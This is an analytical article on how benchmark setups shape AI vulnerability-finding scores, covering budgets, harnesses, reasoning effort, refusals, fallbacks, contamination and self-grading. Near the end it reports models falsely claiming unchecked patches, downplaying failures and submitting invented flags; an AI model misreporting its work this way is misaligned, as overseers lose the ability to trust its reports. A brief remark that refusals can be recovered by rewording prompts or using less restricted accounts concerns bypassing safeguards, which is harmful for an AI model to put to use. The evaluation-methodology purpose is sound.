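A run succeeds if it passes the first three stages. The fourth shows whether the model fixed the vulnerability that the benchmark's creators intended. In the image program, a model might find and fix an overflow in the code for comments instead of the palette bug. It would then pass stage 3 and fail stage 4, even though the overflow is also a real vulnerability.

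Each run ends after 90 minutes or $10, whichever comes first. The first set of results covers 615 tasks.

| Model | Harness | Stage 1: PoC works | Stage 3: patch passes tests | Stage 4: known bug fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini CLI | 29.6% | 22.6% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Codex | 30.2% | 20.7% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 24.9% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code | 18.1% | 10.6% | 3.4% |
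| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OpenHands | 9.3% | 5.4% | 2.3% |

Finding the bug is harder than fixing it. In CyberGym-E2E, when the models were given a working proof of concept and the crash log, Opus 4.5 fixed 82.3% of the bugs and Sonnet 4.5 fixed 77.4%, both in Claude Code.

Only the two Claude models share a harness, so only that comparison is a model swap. Opus 4.5 leads by 8.6 points at stage 3, about four times the standard error if the tasks were independent samples. But more than half of its runs hit the $10 cap. When the team removed the cap and kept the 90-minute limit, it scored 34.1%.

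### The same swap at four prices

The team also reports stage 3 results at lower dollar limits.

| Limit per task | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Model effect (Opus − Sonnet) | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.4% | 2.0% | −1.6 points | 4.4% | 4.7% |
| $2 | 2.0% | 5.5% | −3.5 points | 8.1% | 11.9% |
| $5 | 11.0% | 10.4% | +0.6 points | 14.5% | 17.4% |
| $10 | 19.2% | 10.6% | +8.6 points | 20.7% | 22.6% |

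Opus 4.5 ranks last at $1. At $10 it is level with GPT-5.2-Codex, because the 1.5-point gap between them is smaller than its standard error of about 2.3 points.

Sonnet 4.5 is the better choice on a $2 budget, and Opus 4.5 is better at $10. Each lead is more than three times its standard error, so this reversal is much better supported than most of those between harnesses. Opus costs more per token, and a $2 budget usually runs out before it produces a working patch. Sonnet makes more progress for $2 but gains almost nothing after $5.

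Opus 4.5 ranks first when the models get equal time. Without a dollar cap, it scored 13.9% in 30 minutes, 23.2% in 60 and 34.1% in 90, ahead of the other three models each time. The others still had the $10 cap, which may have held some of them back. The cap probably made little difference to Sonnet 4.5, which scored 10.6% at both 60 and 90 minutes.

Sonnet's plateau applies to a single run, and how a budget is divided between runs can matter as much as its size. When the team gave Sonnet a second attempt at the tasks it had failed, with a summary of the first attempt and an explanation of what had gone wrong, its success rate rose from 10.6% to 15.4%. Raising the limit on the first attempt from $5 to $10 had added only 0.2 points. The same kind of second attempt raised Opus 4.5's success rate from 34.1% to 41.2%.

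Newer models show the same effect on the full set of 920 tasks. With the $10 cap, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 37.9% in Claude Code and GPT-5.4 scored 65.9% in Codex. Without the cap, Opus 4.6 scored 62.6%, which narrowed the gap from 28 points to about 3. The remaining gap could be due to chance, although GPT-5.4 was still capped and ran in a different harness.

### Comparing the harness with the model

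Sonnet 4.5 scored 10.6% in Claude Code and 5.4% in OpenHands. The team attributes the gap to how the harnesses read code. OpenHands often loads whole files, even when only a few lines are relevant, while Claude Code searches for a pattern and reads the matching parts. In the image program, OpenHands might load thousands of lines to show the model one unchecked copy. Those lines fill the context window and use up the budget, so the model explores less of the program before it has to stop.

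It is tempting to compare this with the effect of the model:

- changing the harness for Sonnet 4.5, at $10: 10.6 / 5.4 = 2.0
- changing Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, at $10: 19.2 / 10.6 = 1.8
- the same model change with no dollar cap for Opus: 34.1 / 10.6 = 3.2

Whether the harness or the model matters more depends on the budget. At $10 the harness seems to matter slightly more, with a ratio of 2.0 compared with 1.8 for the model, though 615 tasks are too few to separate the two. If Opus has no spending cap, the model seems to matter much more. The model ratio is only 1.1 at $5, and it is 0.4 at $2 because Opus does worse.

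The harness ratio probably depends on the budget too, but the team ran OpenHands only at $10. A larger budget would narrow the gap if OpenHands mainly runs out of money, but would help less if it mainly fills the context window. The team also didn't run Opus 4.5 in OpenHands. The extra text would cost more with Opus than with Sonnet, so Opus might lose more of its score than Sonnet did. In this way, a dollar cap can make the harness's effect depend on the model even if both models read code equally well.

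### Cheaper models and more attempts

A low price per token doesn't always mean a low price per result. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran several models in one harness on 39 Cybench challenges, three times each, with a cap of $2.10 per attempt. They used the logs to work out how each model would have done under a $0.80 cap.

| Model | At $0.80 | At $2.10 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
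| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 points |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 points |

DeepSeek v4 Flash cost about a sixth as much as GPT-5.5 per tool call but made seven times as many calls. At the higher cap, it cost $1.45 for each challenge solved, compared with $1.16 for GPT-5.5. It was still solving challenges after more than 800 calls, while most models had nearly stopped improving by 50. Limiting every model to 50 calls would have looked neutral but hurt DeepSeek v4 Flash most.

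A cheap model can exploit nearly as many vulnerabilities as more expensive ones. *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) tested a harness called Gondar with several models on 54 vulnerabilities. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each exploited 37 to 41 of them, at a total cost of $2,429 to $3,051 per model. GLM-5 exploited 35 for $392. A team could run GLM-5 six or seven times for the price of one of the other models, though the extra runs might only exploit the same 35 vulnerabilities.

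Extra attempts help most when the harness can check which one succeeded, for example by using a sanitizer to detect memory errors. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of defensive security work, reports a pass rate of 67.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 at $1.85 per attempt and 57.6% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at $0.04. DeepSeek could make 46 attempts for the price of one by Opus, but without a reliable check, somebody would have to choose among the 46 answers.

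### What "high" effort means

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. Each company defines its own levels, and there is no common scale. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) treated "xhigh" for Anthropic's models and "high" for OpenAI's as the same level in the main experiment of *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. That may be sensible, but another team could reasonably match the levels differently.

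Shi and colleagues measured the effect of the setting on GLM-5.1 in SWE-Test. They kept Claude Code as the harness and ran all 60 tasks at each level.

| Effort | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Medium | 28.3% | 3.3% |
| High | 38.3% | 18.3% |

With feedback, high effort produced 23 passes and low effort produced 15. The difference is about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. High effort didn't help the model reach the right function, which it missed in 14 tasks at high effort and 13 at low effort. The gain came from working out what the input had to contain once the model reached that function.

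The ranking is sensitive to reasoning effort. In the main comparison, every model ran at its default effort, and GLM-5.1 came last of seven in Claude Code with 23.3%. At high effort it would have come third, ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and both Kimi models at their defaults. Those models might also improve at a higher setting. Shi and colleagues list the unmatched effort levels as a limitation of their comparison.

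Some models respond much less to higher reasoning effort. When Tal and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code's security review, it found an average of 76% of the known vulnerabilities per application at medium effort and 79% at "xhigh".

Models run at the same reasoning-effort label can also differ greatly in cost. Tal and colleagues set both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna to "xhigh" in OpenAI's Codex Security scanner. Sol cost 35 times as much as Luna but matched only 34 vulnerabilities, while Luna matched 45. Sol's lower count is partly due to the grading, which required the reported lines to be within two lines of the correct ones. Sol often reported lines slightly too early in the file, and a tolerance of ten lines would have given it 37 more matches.

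An experimenter who wants to compare models at equal reasoning effort can run each model at several effort settings and plot the results against cost, so that the comparison doesn't depend on the setting labels meaning the same thing for every model.

### Success as token budgets grow

AISI and the security company Irregular tested how far larger budgets help on private cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. If T is the token budget, the success rate is approximately

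S(T) = a + k log₂ T,

where each doubling of the budget adds k points. With an invented k of 5 points, going from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, which is 4.3 doublings, would add about 22 points. The formula can only hold over a limited range because no success rate can exceed 100%.

Newer models gained more from larger budgets than older ones did, so they had a larger k. The gap between an old model and a new one therefore grows with the budget, and a test with a low budget understates the new model's improvement. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost around $10.

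McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, analysed ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five attempts per task and a limit of 50 million tokens. All ten were still improving at the limit. They measured the remaining growth as

[S(50M) − S(25M)] / log₁₀ 2,

in points per tenfold increase in tokens, and counted a model as still improving if this was at least 1. That is a low bar. With 355 attempts per model, two successes between 25 and 50 million tokens are enough to pass it. The finding shows that the curves had not gone completely flat, but a model could meet the test and have little left to gain.

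AISI deliberately allows only 2.5 million tokens when it estimates the length of tasks that models can complete. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the cap keeps results comparable over time, and that without it the newest models succeed too often for the method to work. AISI acknowledges that the cap understates what these models can do.

Open-ended discovery gives an even stronger reason to run long tests. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 3 million output tokens for each search of a Windows component, without its source code. Across the twelve targets, GPT-6 Sol found 22 new bugs in the second million tokens and 43 in the third. Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash kept filing reports during the third million but found only one and two more bugs, respectively.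 A test that stopped at 2 million tokens could not have shown that GPT-6 Sol was still finding bugs at an increasing rate while the other two had nearly stopped finding new ones. However, the models ran in three different coding harnesses, which may explain some of the difference.

Comparing the models at equal tokens again gave different results from comparing them at equal spending. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost a twentieth as much as Grok 4.7 and found bugs with an estimated bounty value of $68,000, compared with $57,500 for Grok 4.7.

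Raising the time and cost limits doesn't always help. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) tested models on ten business-logic vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let a user do something the program's rules should forbid. With extended limits, 8 of 160 planned attempts succeeded, and five of those had finished within the original limits of 20 minutes and $5. Seven of the ten tasks remained unsolved. The models searched for longer without working out which user, object and state the attack required.

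### Reporting a curve

Readers can't tell from a single score at a single budget whether a model is weak or its budget ran out. *CT0* (2026) argues that a Cybench score without a stated budget "measures the budget as much as the model". McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance over a wide range of budgets and comparing models over the same range. For a model swap, this means plotting a curve of score against budget for each model in the same harness. The curves for the two Claude models in CyberGym-E2E cross somewhere between $2 and $5, and a buyer learns more from that crossing point than from either model's score at $10.

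The experimenter should record the tokens, cost and time used up to each success, so that anyone can redraw the curve for a different limit or recalculate the costs when prices change. The cost per success can be calculated from the same logs by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. AISI and Irregular found that, as the limit on each run increases, the cost per success falls at first, because very short runs rarely finish, and later rises, because more of the money goes to runs that have already gone wrong.

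A curve drawn from the logs of long runs doesn't show how a model would work within a stated budget. Kassianik and colleagues' models weren't told their budgets, so cutting their logs off at $0.80 shows only how far they had got by then. A model told that it had $0.80 might try the easiest approach first. The curve also applies to only one harness, and new runs would be needed to test whether several short runs beat one long one.

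Most cost curves also leave out the cost of having people check the results. Suppose Model A finds 20 bugs for $100 and files 5 false reports, while Model B finds 24 bugs for $60 and files 40 false reports. Model A costs $5 per bug and Model B costs $2.50. If reviewing each report, true or false, costs another $10, Model A costs $17.50 per bug and Model B about $29.

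## Refusals, prior exposure and grading that change with the model

Swapping the model can change the number of successes even if the new model is no better or worse at finding vulnerabilities. The new model may refuse some of the tasks, or its training data may include some of the answers. If the harness uses the model to check its own findings, the new model may apply a stricter or looser standard than the old one did.

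### Models that stop or refuse

o4-mini's low score on CyberGym partly reflects how often it asked the user for confirmation instead of acting, as Wang and colleagues found. In an unattended run, such a question wastes a turn or ends the attempt. A harness could answer every question with an automatic "go ahead". If all models got the same reply, the swap would still be fair, and o4-mini's score would be a better measure of its skill.

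Outright refusals are harder to remove. In PACEbench, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5 and GPT-4o sometimes rejected a request or returned an empty plan when words such as "attack" kept appearing in the prompts or intermediate steps. Other companies' models did not do this. Much of that wording comes from the harness, so changing only the harness's vocabulary could change the measured gap between models. The effect on PACEbench's published scores is unclear because the OpenAI models in its results are GPT-5-mini and o4-mini.

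Allowing several attempts per task hides occasional refusals. PACEbench counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model that randomly refuses 30% of attempts would refuse all five on only about one task in 400, but with one attempt per task it would refuse about 30% of tasks.

DeepSeek-R1 scored zero on PACEbench, with abnormal output and extremely slow responses. Liu and colleagues treat the score as an outlier and suggest that either trouble with the provider's service or strong safety guardrails caused it. They also observed that only OpenAI's models refused, which counts against the guardrail explanation. Researchers can often tell a refusal from a service failure by checking the logs, because a refusal usually leaves a written reply and a service failure leaves an error code.

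### Refusals and fallbacks in CyberBench

Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) runs every model in mini-SWE-agent on 60 PoC tasks and 56 patching tasks. The PoC tasks give the model the source code but no description of the bug, while the patching tasks supply a working PoC and the crash report. Vals AI counts a refusal as a failure.

Some models appear twice, under different kinds of access. Each overall score is the average of the two track scores, and the counts below are the most likely ones that fit that average.

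| Model | Overall score | PoC tasks passed | Patching tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.36% | 15 of 60 | 48 of 56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (CVP) | 74.58% | 37 of 60 | 49 of 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.91% | 25 of 60 | 46 of 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Cyber Range) | 70.30% | 34 of 60 | 47 of 56 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 77.98% | 40 of 60 | 50 of 56 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 39.29% | 0 of 60 | 44 of 56 |

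Vals AI doesn't explain the labels "CVP" and "Cyber Range", but they probably mark access with fewer restrictions on security work. If so, safeguards account for a 19-point difference between two entries for Opus 5.5, which is as large as many of the gaps between different models.

Replacing GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol appears to lower the score by 39 points, nearly all of them on the PoC tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol's runs lasted less than four minutes on average, compared with twelve for GPT-6 Sol, which suggests that it refused the PoC tasks or that OpenAI's safeguards blocked them. A large drop in skill is unlikely, because the two models patch almost equally well.

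Providers sometimes have another model answer a risky request. Vals AI marks the results affected by this fallback, names the models that responded, and gives an alternative score that counts those tasks as failures.

A fallback breaks the model swap because the results no longer belong to one model. If a share f of the tasks falls back, the score is

(1 − f) × (new model's success rate) + f × (fallback model's success rate),

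with each rate taken over the tasks that model handled. Suppose the new model solves 60% of its tasks, the fallback model solves 30%, and 40% of tasks fall back. The score is 48%, which describes neither model. If the fallback is also the old model in the comparison, the experiment compares that model with itself on 40% of the tasks. With a 30% success rate for the old model throughout, the measured effect would be 18 points instead of 30. A fallback can also begin partway through a run, so that one model reads the code and another writes the file.

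### Scoring a refusal

Two models can swap ranks depending on whether refusals are counted as failures or excluded. In a hypothetical example, Model A attempts all 100 tasks and solves 40, while Model B refuses 40 and solves 30 of the other 60. Model A leads 40% to 30% if refusals count as failures, but Model B leads 50% to 40% if they are excluded.

| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
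| Refusals count as failures | 40% | 30% |
| Refusals excluded for Model B only | 40% | 50% |
| Both models scored on the 60 tasks that Model B attempted | 55% | 50% |

Model B ranks ahead under the second rule only because the tasks it refused were harder. Model A solved 33 of the 60 tasks that Model B attempted but only 7 of the 40 that it refused. Excluding the refused tasks for both models makes the comparison fair, but the result covers only the kinds of task that Model B accepts. If Model B had attempted every task, its success rate could have been anywhere from 30% to 70%.

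For a customer with ordinary access, a refusal is a failure, because a refused task finds no bugs. Estimating what a model could do for an attacker who bypasses its safeguards requires running it without them. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, evaluators in a government assessment of Kimi K3 tested the American closed models with system-level safeguards turned off, although the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. The assessment therefore compares abilities, and an ordinary customer would probably get less from the American models than it implies.

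### Skill removed in training

A developer can also reduce a model's hacking ability itself. Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, that Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company's launch post of 24 October 2026 describes how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Removing cyberattack material from the training data lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The earlier Kimi K3 had scored 33%.

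On that test, replacing Kimi K3 with K3.1 Pro gains 48 points, and an unfiltered K3.1 Pro would have gained 57.5. The 9.5-point difference is a real part of the model effect, unlike points lost to refusals, which rewording the prompt or getting an account with fewer restrictions can recover. Those methods can't restore a skill that the model never learned, though further training on the public weights might. The lower score is still weak evidence about K3.1 Pro's general programming ability, because Moonshot reduced this skill deliberately.

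### Success before and after the training cutoff

To test whether a model remembers bugs from its training, researchers usually compare its success on vulnerabilities from before and after its cutoff, the date when its training data ends. The table gives four such comparisons, with 95% intervals calculated from the published rates.

| Benchmark and model | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Drop | 95% interval for the drop |
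|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% | 12.1% | −0.2 points | −6 to 5 |
| CyberGym, GPT-4.1 | 9.7% | 5.6% | 4.1 points | 0 to 8 |
| CyberGym-E2E, Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.4% | 18.8% | 0.6 points | −9 to 10 |
| CyberGym-E2E, GPT-5.2 | 21.7% | 13.0% | 8.7 points | −2 to 19 |

For the CyberGym intervals, the later group is the 139 tasks from after July 2024 that Wang and colleagues added. For the CyberGym-E2E intervals, the group sizes are the ones that best fit the published percentages and p-values, with 69 later tasks for Opus 4.5 and 46 for GPT-5.2.

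Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination has no strong effect on CyberGym. *CyberGym-E2E* calls its results on earlier and later tasks "statistically indistinguishable" and considers them consistent with memorisation having no significant effect. For GPT-5.2, Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.19, but the later group is too small for this to show that the rates are equal. GPT-5.2 solved 6 of the 46 later tasks and would have solved about 10 at its earlier rate. If its true success rate fell by 8.7 points, a test with 46 later tasks would miss the fall about three times in four. Detecting it with 80% probability would take about 220 later tasks.

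To show that memorisation has little effect, a researcher would choose the largest harmless drop in advance, say 3 points, and show that the whole interval lies below it. None of the four intervals lies entirely below 3 points. Even the two Claude models, whose success rates barely changed, could have lost nearly half their success on unfamiliar bugs without these tests detecting it.

A significant drop would not prove memorisation either, because later bugs may be harder. OSS-Fuzz has tested some projects for years, so the remaining bugs could be more obscure. Opus 4.5's steady results are some evidence against this explanation for GPT-5.2's drop, though the two models' later groups begin three months apart.

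Prior exposure biases a model swap only if it helps one model more than the other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led GPT-4.1 by 2.2 points on CyberGym's older tasks and by 6.5 points on the newer ones. In CyberGym-E2E, where the two models also ran in different harnesses, GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.5 by 2.3 points on tasks from before the cutoffs and trailed by 5.8 points on later ones. Each shift is only slightly larger than its standard error, so both could be due to chance. But a bias of that size would be as large as the differences between models that these benchmarks report.

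### Different cutoffs and network access

In the CyberGym-E2E analysis, Opus 4.5 has a training cutoff of May 2025 and GPT-5.2 has one of August 2025. A bug that became public in June 2025 was therefore absent from Opus 4.5's training data but may have been in GPT-5.2's.

Two hypothetical models each solve 30% of the bugs they saw in training and 20% of the bugs they did not. Model B has seen every bug in the benchmark, while Model A, which has an earlier training cutoff, has seen only half. Model B therefore scores 30% and Model A scores 25%, although they are equally skilled. Newer models usually have later cutoffs, so this bias will tend to exaggerate the benefit of upgrading.

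Using only bugs from after the later of the two cutoffs removes most of the bias, but it may leave too few tasks for a useful comparison. The dates are also imperfect, because a fix can appear in public source code before the bug report does. Vals AI uses vulnerabilities from after CyberGym's original period, which ended in April 2025. This helps with models trained before then, but a model with a 2026 cutoff could have seen many of these vulnerabilities.

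A target with non-public vulnerabilities, such as Conduit, protects better against prior exposure. An experimenter could test for memory more directly by giving a model the bug's description without the source code and asking for a PoC. If a complicated input worked on the first try, it would be hard to explain except by memory.

If the harness lets a model search the web or download the project's current version, the model can find the patch, the advisory or a published PoC, even if it never saw them in training. A copy of the project's version history can also contain the fix. In one of Wang and colleagues' example runs, GPT-4.1 installs a missing program for viewing binary files, which normally requires a network connection. They don't report that any model looked up an answer, but the example shows why a harness needs to limit what a model can download.

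If the network is open and one model searches it more readily than the other, that model's extra successes look like skill at analysing code. For version 1.1 of CyberBench, Vals AI reran all its results with offline sandboxes and a stricter grader, and it warns against comparing the new scores with the old ones. If a task needs network access, the experimenter can limit access to a package server and record every request.

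### Models that judge their own findings

Each model in DeepSec re-checks its own reports, so changing the model changes both how bugs are found and how the reports are judged. Galea Curmi and Wilde examined the reports that 12 models had dropped over two runs each. The models had explicitly rejected 1,232 reports. Later review found that 680 of these were true, 541 were false and 11 were uncertain.

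More than half of the rejections were therefore mistakes, but many did no harm because the model had kept another report of the same defect. With duplicates removed, the models kept 3,979 genuine defects and lost 455, or about 10%. These figures include ordinary bugs and count a defect again for each run that found it.

All the models judged findings under the same instructions, which warned that models tend to see bugs that aren't there and said that a finding is probably false if the model can't construct a concrete attack. The models applied these instructions very differently. GPT-5.6 Sol kept 98.2% of the genuine defects it had noticed, while the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro kept 77.4%.

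These differences can change the measured gap between two models. In mini-SWE-agent, GLM-5.3 averaged 121 confirmed vulnerabilities per run and Kimi K3 averaged 83. GLM-5.3 kept 87.2% of the genuine defects it found, and Kimi K3 kept 96.8%. If those rates also hold for vulnerabilities alone, GLM-5.3 found about 139 per run and Kimi K3 about 86, so the gap would have been about 53 instead of 38 if neither model had rejected any true findings. Later review can't correct this loss, because the main counts include only findings that the model kept.

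Self-judgment is still appropriate for a team that plans to use the whole system as is. Galea Curmi and Wilde chose it partly because few practitioners would act on a model's unfiltered output. But comparing how well two models find bugs requires using the same judge for both.

### Shared judges and execution

Galea Curmi and Wilde suggest that future work use a shared judge, meaning one model that reviews every other model's findings under the same instructions.

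If the unfiltered reports are saved, a single judge can review all of them without a new search. The experimenter should remove the models' names and mix the reports. Having each of two models judge both sets of findings would also separate the effect of changing the finder from the effect of changing the judge.

A shared judge can still be unfair if it favors explanations written in the style of its own model family or rejects subtle bugs that it can't follow. Galea Curmi and Wilde also cite research in which superficial changes to an answer fooled model judges. People could check for uneven grading by reviewing a sample of each model's reports and comparing the judge's error rates across models.

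Execution-based grading avoids these problems by running the proposed input or patch. The rule is the same for every model, and a persuasive explanation doesn't affect the result. Models sometimes claim successes they haven't achieved, so a grader that trusted their accounts would favour the models that exaggerated most. In a sample of 200 logs from Opus 4.5, *CyberGym-E2E* found cases in which the model claimed a successful patch without checking it, or emphasised the steps that worked and played down the failures. Models in PACEbench submitted invented flags, which the automatic check rejected.

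Grading by execution covers only flaws that a test can detect. A sanitizer catches the palette overflow but misses flaws that let a caller get around a gateway's policies, and those flaws are the largest group of vulnerabilities on Conduit. Bad patches can also pass the tests. *CyberGym-E2E* found a few that added a check where the program crashed but left the underlying fault in place, and it still counted them as successes. Vals AI makes it harder for bad patches to pass by comparing each patched program with the maintainers' fixed version on hidden inputs.

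Requiring a PoC also combines two skills if the model under test has to write it. A model that recognises a bug but can't build the triggering file gets no credit. Galea Curmi and Wilde grade the evidence for each finding on six levels:

1. The model reports the finding.
2. The same model keeps it after a second review.
3. Another model reviews it and doesn't refute it.
4. A PoC works on a local copy of the program.
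5. The PoC works on the vulnerable version but not on the patched one.
6. A maintainer or a public vulnerability record confirms it.

Publishing each model's count at every level would show whether a gap between two models comes from finding bugs, judging them or proving them.
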